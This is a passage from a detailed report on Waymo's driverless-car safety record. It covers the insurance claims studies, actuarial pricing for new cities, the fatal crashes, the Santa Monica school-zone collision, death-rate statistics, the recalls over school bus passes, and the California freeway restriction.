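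Matching by zip code is cruder than matching by the half-mile cells in Waymo's crash comparison. A San Francisco resident's claims may come from a freeway commute, and Waymo hardly drove on freeways at the time. Including freeways probably makes the human drivers look slightly better.

The first study also has some evidence about careful human drivers, a comparison missing from most of the crash research. Waymo's trained staff drove its cars manually for 14.4 million miles to collect data and had 2.22 property-damage claims per million miles, 34 percent fewer than the benchmark. The driverless cars had 0.78, but that rate was based on only three claims, and the two intervals overlapped. The second study's driverless rate of 0.36 (interval 0.16 to 0.68) is clearly below the staff's interval of 1.52 to 3.13. The staff may have driven on different roads and at different times, but the result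 suggests that drunk and careless drivers don't fully account for Waymo's advantage over ordinary drivers.

The second study added a benchmark of recent cars, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking. This helps separate the effect of Waymo's driving from the effect of newer cars. Drivers of recent cars had roughly 15 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Even that difference may not be due to the cars, because people who buy new ones may drive differently.

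### How strong the evidence is

Di Lillo and colleagues published the first study in the journal *Heliyon* in July 2024. The second, which has the stronger results, is a technical report from Swiss Re and Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors worked for Waymo, as did four of the second's six. Swiss Re has good reason to measure the risk correctly, since a reinsurer that underestimates it loses money, but it may also want Waymo's business. The claims come from private company records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, which is a bigger problem than the shared authorship. Waymo's crash comparison is easier to check.

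The human claim rate also depends on estimated mileage, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticized as possibly inaccurate. In the first study, the researchers had two mileage estimates and chose the one that gave the lower human claim rate. In the second study, mileage error could explain the whole difference in property-damage claim rates only if human drivers had driven about eight times as far as estimated.

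Late and unsettled claims are a more serious weakness, particularly for injuries. Because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly, about three-quarters of the driverless miles in the first study came in the seven months or so before the cutoff, while the human claims had at least a year and a half to emerge. In the second study, about 70 percent of the driverless miles came in the last nine months. Di Lillo and colleagues argue that late claims are less likely for Waymo because its cars detect crashes immediately. That helps with unnoticed scrapes, but someone can still develop neck pain and hire a lawyer months later.

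Some claims were also still open when the second study came out, so classifying them meant judging whether Waymo would have to pay. Because there were only two injury claims, adding or reclassifying a few would noticeably change the percentage. If four more had arrived later, Waymo would have had 6 injury claims instead of the expected 25, a reduction of 76 percent with an interval of 48 to 91 percent. The claims data are therefore good evidence of a large reduction in harm caused to others, but weak evidence that the reduction is as large as 92 percent.

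The data are also old. The 25.3 million miles are about 9 percent of Waymo's driverless mileage through June 2026, and the company now drives that far roughly every seven weeks. The data include no public rides in Ojai vans or on freeways, and no driving in Atlanta or the ten areas that opened in 2026. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

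Nobody appears to have published a newer claims study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, from autumn 2026, still cites only the Swiss Re work for claims evidence. At the second study's rates, Waymo would have had about 97 property-damage claims and 21 injury claims through June 2026. That many injury claims would narrow the interval for the reduction to about 88 to 95 percent. An update would therefore be valuable, and Waymo presumably has the data for one. Waymo's partnership with the insurer Allianz may eventually produce more evidence. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that the partnership covers claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany.

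### What insurers still want to know

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write 53 percent of US automobile insurance, argues that insurers don't yet have enough data to charge different rates for automated and human-driven miles. It says they first need credible loss data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

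NAMIC supports automated driving in principle. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), written for a Senate hearing, NAMIC called the technology's potential to reduce crashes "extraordinary" but said "legitimate questions remain about the completeness and reliability of industry-reported data". It backs a bill that would require companies to report mileage and unplanned stoppages to NHTSA. Insurers have a commercial interest in this information. APCIA (2026), another insurers' association, also wants its members to be able to identify the driving systems and software in each car.

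These demands are consistent with the Swiss Re results. Most insurers sell policies to private drivers and need to price many makes of car, so a good record for one company's taxis is of limited use to them. They also need to know how much claims cost, whereas the Swiss Re comparison counts claims. If Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims but each cost 12.5 times as much, the total cost would be the same.

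Each claim could plausibly cost more for Waymo than for a private driver, because a jury may award more against a large technology company and an injured person may sue over a defective product as well as negligent driving. A leading underwriter warned that lower injury rates might not reduce robotaxi liability losses in US courts, according to Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026). ("Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards.) Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* also discusses the shift toward product liability, and whether the available data reflect the software now on the road. High awards would hurt Waymo's finances, but they wouldn't mean that its cars injure more people.

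### Pricing a new city

An insurer covering Waymo in a new city has to set a price before the cars have any record there. Jang's pricing paper starts from a standard actuarial method called credibility weighting:

Estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate for all cities

Z = the city's miles ÷ (the city's miles + K)

The constant K is larger when a city's results vary a lot by chance and smaller when cities really differ from one another. Without public claims data for each city, Jang used 648 crashes from federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026. The results imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record counts for half of its estimate. Phoenix had 47 million miles and a weight of 0.46, so its estimate rose from 2.9 crashes per million miles to 4.4, closer to the average of 5.6. Austin had only 7 million miles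 and a weight of 0.12, so its estimate fell from 10.2 to 6.1.

A new city has no recorded miles, so this formula gives it the overall average, whatever its streets are like. Jang's extension gives each pair of cities a similarity score based on features such as road layout, intersections, pedestrian numbers and human crash rates. The estimate for a new city then gives more weight to the cities it resembles.

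For example, Waymo might have operated in only one city, with 2 claims per million miles where an insurer would otherwise expect 4. If it then entered two new cities, with similarities to the first of 0.9 and 0.2, the model would estimate their claim rates separately. The model works with ratios, so it would multiply 4 by one-half raised to the power of the similarity, giving about 2.1 claims per million miles for the more similar city and 3.5 for the other. The first city's record would also remove 81 percent of the model's uncertainty (measured as variance) about how the more similar city differs from the average, but only 4 percent for the other.

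In Jang's real estimates, the range for Denver, which resembles both Austin and Phoenix, is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. Miami's range is wider, at 0.05 to 11.3, even though its similarity to San Francisco (0.80) is slightly higher than Denver's to Austin (0.76). The ranges depend on both similarity and how precisely the model can estimate the effects of local conditions such as rain and road layout. The figures are unsuitable for setting insurance prices because the middle estimates, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami, are far below the rate in every city where Waymo had a record. The likely reason is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version behind about 99 percent of the crashes.

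When Jang predicted each of the four cities' crashes from the other three, using the similarity scores also did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. A simulation suggested that about twelve cities would be needed to detect a benefit. Waymo now operates in more than twelve, but most of its new areas have little mileage.

By the same reasoning, a record from city streets would count for little on freeways, although Jang tested this reasoning only on whole cities. Even a good similarity score could fail to reflect the relevant danger, because it is based on features that matter to human drivers. Jang warns that it may not capture new kinds of failure around construction zones or emergency vehicles, and Waymo's freeway service had problems in construction zones.

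## Deaths and serious crashes

Waymo's cars have been in three known fatal crashes while driving without a human, in San Francisco, Tempe and Dallas. Each crash killed one person outside the Waymo, and investigators have not blamed the Waymo in any of them. The list comes from *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), which draws on federal reports and police accounts through August 2026. Reyes is a Texas injury lawyer seeking crash victims as clients, so he has little reason to leave out a fatal crash.

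### The fatal crashes

On the evening of January 19, 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light at Sixth and Harrison Streets in San Francisco. The crash involved six other vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. A human driver in the Waymo's position would have had almost no chance to get out of the way. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one in the US to involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* reports that the Tesla was going about 95 mph and that police arrested its driver for vehicular manslaughter.

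In a fatal crash in Tempe at about 1:30 a.m. on September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo near Arizona State University. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), Waymo said its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle struck the rider less than a second after the first collision and drove off. In its federal report, Waymo added that the car had slowed to 8 mph and that the motorcycle hit its left rear corner. Police later identified a Camaro driver in connection with a pending hit-and-run charge.

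The Tempe crash is the hardest of the three to interpret. As Reyes points out, the hit-and-run charge doesn't explain why the motorcycle ran into the Waymo. The rider may have been going too fast or following too closely, or the Waymo may have slowed in a way the rider didn't expect. The published details of that first impact come mostly from Waymo.

The third crash happened late on August 7, 2026, on Maple Avenue in Dallas, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A pedestrian stepped into the street outside a crosswalk, and an SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him from behind. The impact threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where he struck the left rear side of an empty Waymo. He died in the hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Waymo's account that its car was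 going 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet ahead, then slowed to 5 mph in case he crossed into its lane. Police said nobody was at fault, although Reyes treats their account as preliminary.

The Dallas crash resembles one in San Francisco in 2023, when a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her. Alvarez cites the autonomous-vehicle veteran Brad Templeton, who argues that Cruise did not cause the first collision. Templeton also argues that Cruise's handling of the aftermath, including its dealings with regulators, helped end the company. In Dallas, Waymo's car stopped at once, and the company gave police and the public the car's speed and detection data.

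A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to apply the same rule to both when counting crashes they did not cause. Someone else started all three of these crashes, but dropping them and comparing the remaining zero with a human rate that includes blameless drivers would exaggerate Waymo's advantage. In San Francisco, the drivers waiting beside the Waymo were also blameless, and a human benchmark would count their cars.

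### Other serious crashes

Very few of the crashes Waymo reports are this severe. After removing duplicates, Reyes counted 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file for June 2025 through July 2026, of which 1,200 involved a Waymo. The Tempe crash was the only fatal one. Four other Waymo reports are labeled "serious" with hospitalization and nine "moderate" with hospitalization, so about 1 percent of the reports fall into these top categories.

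Several recent crashes follow the same pattern as the fatal ones. On July 26, 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously hurt, and two Waymo riders alleged lesser injuries. The same month in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In September, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes against traffic and hit a Waymo that was slowing for it, seriously injuring the SUV's driver, The Machine Record reported. All three accounts draw on Waymo's own reports to NHTSA.

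A crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, is better documented because there is surveillance video. The video shows an oncoming vehicle hitting one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The impact pushed that Waymo into the other. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that three people went to the hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Local reports that day said the most badly hurt person was the driver of the SUV that hit the Waymo, and police suspected speeding. If the driver later died, this would be the fourth fatal crash.

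Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on only three such crashes through June 2026. Waymo's area figures imply that two happened in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in greater Phoenix. The San Francisco and Tempe deaths are presumably two of the three, so other people probably started most of these crashes too.

The count will probably rise. From July to September 2026 there were at least four reports of serious or fatal crashes, including the one in Dallas. Not all belong in the same comparison, because Waymo's data page doesn't yet cover Miami or Dallas and includes a serious injury only if police confirm it. But two were in Los Angeles, where the page showed no serious crashes in 67 million miles, so the Los Angeles count may rise above zero in the next updates.

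### The Santa Monica crash

The crash that raised the most questions about Waymo's own driving caused only minor injuries. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, reconstructed the crash from school and vehicle camera footage in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

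The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, but its front right side hit her. She fell, walked to the curb and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until police came.

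Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so both lower figures come from Waymo.

Simple physics shows how small a difference in reaction time this claim requires. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it has braked:

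v² = v₀² − 2ad

Here v₀ is the starting speed, v is the speed after braking for a distance d, and a is the deceleration. If both drivers brake hard, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 11 feet and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 4 feet. At 17 mph a car covers the 7-foot difference in just over a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its system began braking about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have, which is plausible.

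It is harder to say whether the car should have been going 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have slowed down in the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts Koopman's standard with one based on a driver who is always attentive and never tired. Koopman's standard also requires the driver to anticipate that a child might appear, not just react quickly when one does.

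The same physics supports Koopman's point. If the Waymo had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same 11 feet, it would have stopped just short of the girl. An attentive human with the reaction time implied by Waymo's model would also have stopped in time from 10 mph. These estimates are rough because the published speeds are rounded and the girl was moving, so a slower car would have met her at a different point. Still, approaching slightly slower could have mattered as much as Waymo's faster reaction time.

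Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 cars. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time, the nearby school and the children present, as well as compliance with speed limits around schools and the car's response after the impact. The speed limit may be important because a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo either sped up just after leaving the 15 mph zone or exceeded the limit inside it.

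Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could also clarify how much warning the car had. In its opening document, NHTSA described several double-parked vehicles and a crossing guard, while the NTSB later described a line of traffic at a stop sign. In either case, a driver who sees parents stopped outside a school has reason to expect children.

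Neither agency has published a conclusion. Both have also looked into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. The NTSB opened its school bus inquiry on the day of the Santa Monica crash, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. NHTSA opened a recall query in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

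### What the mileage can show about deaths

Human drivers also kill people very rarely per mile, so even hundreds of millions of miles reveal little about a fleet's death rate. Suppose a fleet averages r deaths per mile and drives n miles. It should then have rn deaths on average. If the deaths are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of having none:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is 5 percent when rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have at least one death in n miles more than 95 percent of the time.

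In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, applied this method to a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

The required distance grows quickly once someone has died. With one death, the calculation uses the probability of zero or one deaths, e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is 4.74. The table gives the results for higher counts.

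| Deaths recorded | Value of rn at the 95% bound | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026, which would have almost met RAND's standard if there had been no deaths. With the two deaths in San Francisco and Tempe, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in RAND's example. The best estimate of the rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, but it is too uncertain to show whether Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers.

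At RAND's rate, a fleet would average about three deaths over this distance. Its chance of having exactly two would be 23 percent, about the same as the 25 percent chance for a fleet with half that rate.

A fleet that really was twice as safe as human drivers would typically have driven about 1.1 billion miles and had six deaths before the upper bound on its death rate fell below the human rate. At its recent pace of around 6 million miles a week, Waymo would need about two and a half more years to reach that total. By then, software changes would have made the result partly out of date.

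Waiting for that evidence could lead to more deaths. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modeled introducing automated cars at different times and found that deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument depends on the cars already being at least a little safer than human drivers. Data on deaths can't yet show this for Waymo, so the argument has to rely on the injury and airbag results.

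### Deaths, fatal crashes and crashed vehicles

RAND's figure counts deaths, but most of Waymo's comparisons count crashed vehicles. The San Francisco crash killed one person and involved seven vehicles, so it adds one to a count of deaths and seven to a count of vehicles in fatal crashes.

If human drivers cover 10 billion miles and have 100 fatal crashes, which involve 150 vehicles and kill 110 people, their rates per 100 million miles are 1.0 fatal crashes, 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes and 1.1 deaths. A small driverless fleet that is equally safe would also have about 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million of its own miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of 1.1 deaths would wrongly make the fleet look 36 percent more dangerous.

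RAND's rate is therefore only a rough benchmark for Waymo's fatal crashes, and this mismatch makes Waymo look worse. The rate also covers all US roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

Waymo also avoids measuring people hurt per mile, because that rate can change with the size of the fleet. As the fleet grows, more crashes will involve two Waymos, as the Phoenix crash in November did, so the same number of victims will be spread over more Waymo miles. The rate would fall even if the cars drove no better. Researchers also can't calculate the rate from the federal reports, which record only the worst injury in each crash and not how many people were hurt.

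Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will add a comparison when its calculations suggest that a difference could be detectable. Its researchers estimate that a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would need to drive 340 million miles, a distance Waymo probably passed in September or October 2026. Waymo's reason is sound for the data through June, but it could still publish the count with a wide confidence interval, as it already does for serious crashes in Atlanta, where a count of zero is not statistically significant either.

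### The Chandler reconstruction

There are too few deaths to compare, so Waymo relies partly on its cars' design to argue that they are safer. It says they are built to reduce or eliminate the leading causes of fatal crashes, which are speeding, impaired or distracted driving, and unbelted passengers. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since a computer can't be drunk and the cars follow speed limits. But the cars could still cause deaths in ways that human drivers rarely or never do.

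Waymo researchers also reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the Waymo Driver in place of a human driver. Waymo reports that the system avoided 100 percent of the fatal crashes when it replaced the driver whose action started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced a driver who had to react.

For example, a driver might run a red light and hit a car crossing on green. In the initiating role, the Waymo Driver replaces the driver who ran the light and avoids the crash by stopping. In the responding role, it has the green light and must notice the other car early enough to brake or steer away. The Waymo Driver avoided every crash as initiator, but obeying traffic laws is often enough to do that. The 82 percent it avoided as responder is a better test of driving skill. Some of the other 18 percent may have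 been unavoidable, since a driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car arriving from behind at 95 mph.

The results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the crash. Investigators have to estimate speeds and paths from physical evidence and witnesses, and a small error can turn a near miss into a collision, as the Santa Monica speeds show. The simulation also has to predict how the Waymo's sensors would have performed and how other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently from the original. Waymo has an interest in the results, and outsiders can't check them as easily as its crash counts.

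The researchers started with situations in which a human driver had a fatal crash, so the test measures how many of those deaths the system might prevent. Even with a perfect simulator, it couldn't measure how many deaths the system might cause in situations that people usually handle safely, such as an unusual road closure. To estimate the total effect on deaths, researchers would also need simulations of ordinary driving in which nobody crashed, or many more miles on real roads.

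Waymo's real record is a weak check on the Chandler results. If its cars were equally likely to be in either role, the two percentages would average 91 percent fewer fatal crashes. If human-driven vehicles would have been in about four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, as in the imaginary example above, Waymo would be expected to have been in about 0.4, with about a 6 percent chance of two or more. Waymo had been in two by June 2026, slightly more than the simulations suggest, but chance could easily explain the difference. Chain-reaction crashes like the one in San Francisco may also be harder to avoid than the crashes in the Chandler sample.

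## Recalls and regulators' orders

Waymo filed eight safety recalls with NHTSA between February 2024 and November 2026. Regulators responded most strongly to cars passing stopped school buses and to cars driving into closed freeway lanes. Neither problem led to a reported collision, but both continued after Waymo updated its software to stop them.

### Recalling a fleet with one owner

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must send NHTSA a Part 573 report, which describes the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. If the vehicles belong to private owners, the manufacturer must then contact the owners, and some vehicles are never repaired. Waymo owns all of its cars and installs every update itself, so its cars may keep carrying passengers throughout a recall.

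Waymo often finishes the repair before it files the recall. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Waymo updated its whole fleet by January 12, 2024, and filed the recall on February 16, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). It waited longer to file a recall for a fault that made cars hit gates and chains across the road. Waymo completed that update in December 2024 and filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) in May 2025, a year after NHTSA began investigating. The agency had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more.

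Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive or order a quick software change. The company's Safety Board then decides whether the fault calls for a recall.

Some of the defects appear only in an unusual combination of circumstances. The second recall followed one low-speed collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a crash required four conditions: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the software rated it as unlikely to cause damage, it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

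The table lists all eight recalls. Details of the two from November 2026 come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Details of the other six come from Waymo's filings.

| Filed | Defect | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle will move | 444 | Software update, finished before filing |
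| June 2024 | Poor avoidance of poles standing within the road | 672 | Software and map updates, finished before filing |
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update, finished before filing |
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | 3,067 | Software update, finished before filing |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final remedy |
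| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then a software update finished on June 29 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | 4,488 | Cars kept off freeways, no final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | Mishandling manual traffic control at intersections | 4,488 | Software update, finished before filing |

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth, which agrees with this list.

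The number of cars in a Waymo recall reflects the size of the fleet and indicates almost nothing about how serious the fault was. Every Waymo filing lists 100 percent of the recalled cars as having the defect, because they all run the affected software. The number of cars per recall grew tenfold in less than three years, mainly because the fleet grew.

Rivers, working from the new recall documents, puts the November recalls at 4,488 cars, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Some confusion comes from an older number. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, lists a press report that gives the November figure as 3,871, which was the count in the June filing.

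The two counts also cover different cars. The June recall applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls include the sixth generation too, so the difference of 617 cars is not an exact measure of growth. However, the flood recall covered both generations and included only 3,791 cars in April, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so Waymo probably added most of the 617 after the spring.

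### School buses

When a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road, this includes drivers coming from the opposite direction.

A long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble around school buses until Waymo changed the separate software that predicts what other road users intend to do. The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus while its stop arm was still out.

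A media report of one incident in Georgia prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covering an estimated 2,000 cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Atlanta Public Schools reported six illegal passes in all, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

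Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and on October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed the fix in stages between November 5 and November 17.

Austin's school district sent Waymo a letter that month listing 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The letter said the updates were "clearly not working as intended", GovTech reported. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when buses pick up and drop off children, according to The Robot Report.

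The fix took 12 days to reach every car, so some of the five passes after the update may have involved cars that did not have it yet.

Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service. It said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". He also pointed to Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians.

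Waymo submitted the filing on December 10, reporting 12 citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. The two school districts had counted a total of 25 passes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because police don't cite every violation and Waymo included only citations it traced to this fault. The recall covered one known cause of illegal passes, and there could be others.

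In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB used the bus's cameras to reconstruct one such case, which happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

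The software fault from the autumn doesn't explain the pass on East Oltorf Street. The car stopped correctly, but a worker then gave it the wrong answer. This was still a failure of Waymo's service, and the update could not have prevented it, because a worker's mistake could send the car past a bus. The district reported another pass two days later, of a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for either pass.

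On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the December recall had fixed the defect. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

This is strong evidence that the passes continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced them. School was in session for about two months between the faulty release and the remedy date, and for about eight months between the remedy date and the query. If the update had cut monthly incidents by 70 percent, more than half of all the incidents would still have happened after it. Waymo also drove many more miles in 2026, so its cars met more buses. The query should show how much the rate fell and whether the later passes have the same cause.

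### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's problems on freeways began in Phoenix, five months after the company opened freeway rides to the public. On April 11, 2026, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five cars did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software, which in some cases failed to recognize the construction zone and in others gave too much priority to avoiding a different freeway hazard and steered through the cones to avoid it.

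Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had "identified an area of improvement". The Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, and Waymo filed the first version on June 17, when it could describe the remedy only in general terms.

The final remedy included new software that recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Some of these measures only limit the danger once a car is inside, which suggests that Waymo did not expect to prevent every entry.

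Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, according to its amended filing, and all the cars had the new software by June 29. The filing gives no date for the return of passengers, so the public may have had to wait until the end of July for freeway rides.

After the remedy, Waymos still entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers. That makes 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, so drivers on Bay Area freeway crews had little reason to feel safer in the autumn. These counts don't show whether the cars improved, because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

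### The California order

The three entries on November 9 were almost certainly the ones on US 101 near Burlingame that led the California DMV to act, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dated them to the same week.

A day later, according to Rivers, another Waymo moved onto the shoulder to try to get around a traffic break, in which police use a patrol car as a rolling roadblock to slow all the lanes behind it. The police blocked the Waymo's way. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter links the case for the order to incidents on US 101 and Interstate 280, and notes that a clip of the attempt had spread widely online.

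The DMV made its "imminent hazard" finding on November 11 because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, also said that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in response to what happened on May 18. The DMV was therefore judging whether Waymo could fix a known fault, as well as the fault itself.

The restriction also covers driverless testing. Waymo can continue testing with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

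By November 17, Waymo had also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California has no authority over freeways in other states, but the cars in Phoenix run the same software as those in San Francisco, so it would have been hard for Waymo to argue that the danger was limited to California.

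Waymo filed its two latest recalls on November 19. The first concerns the closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that, as of November 30, Waymo was still working on the remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

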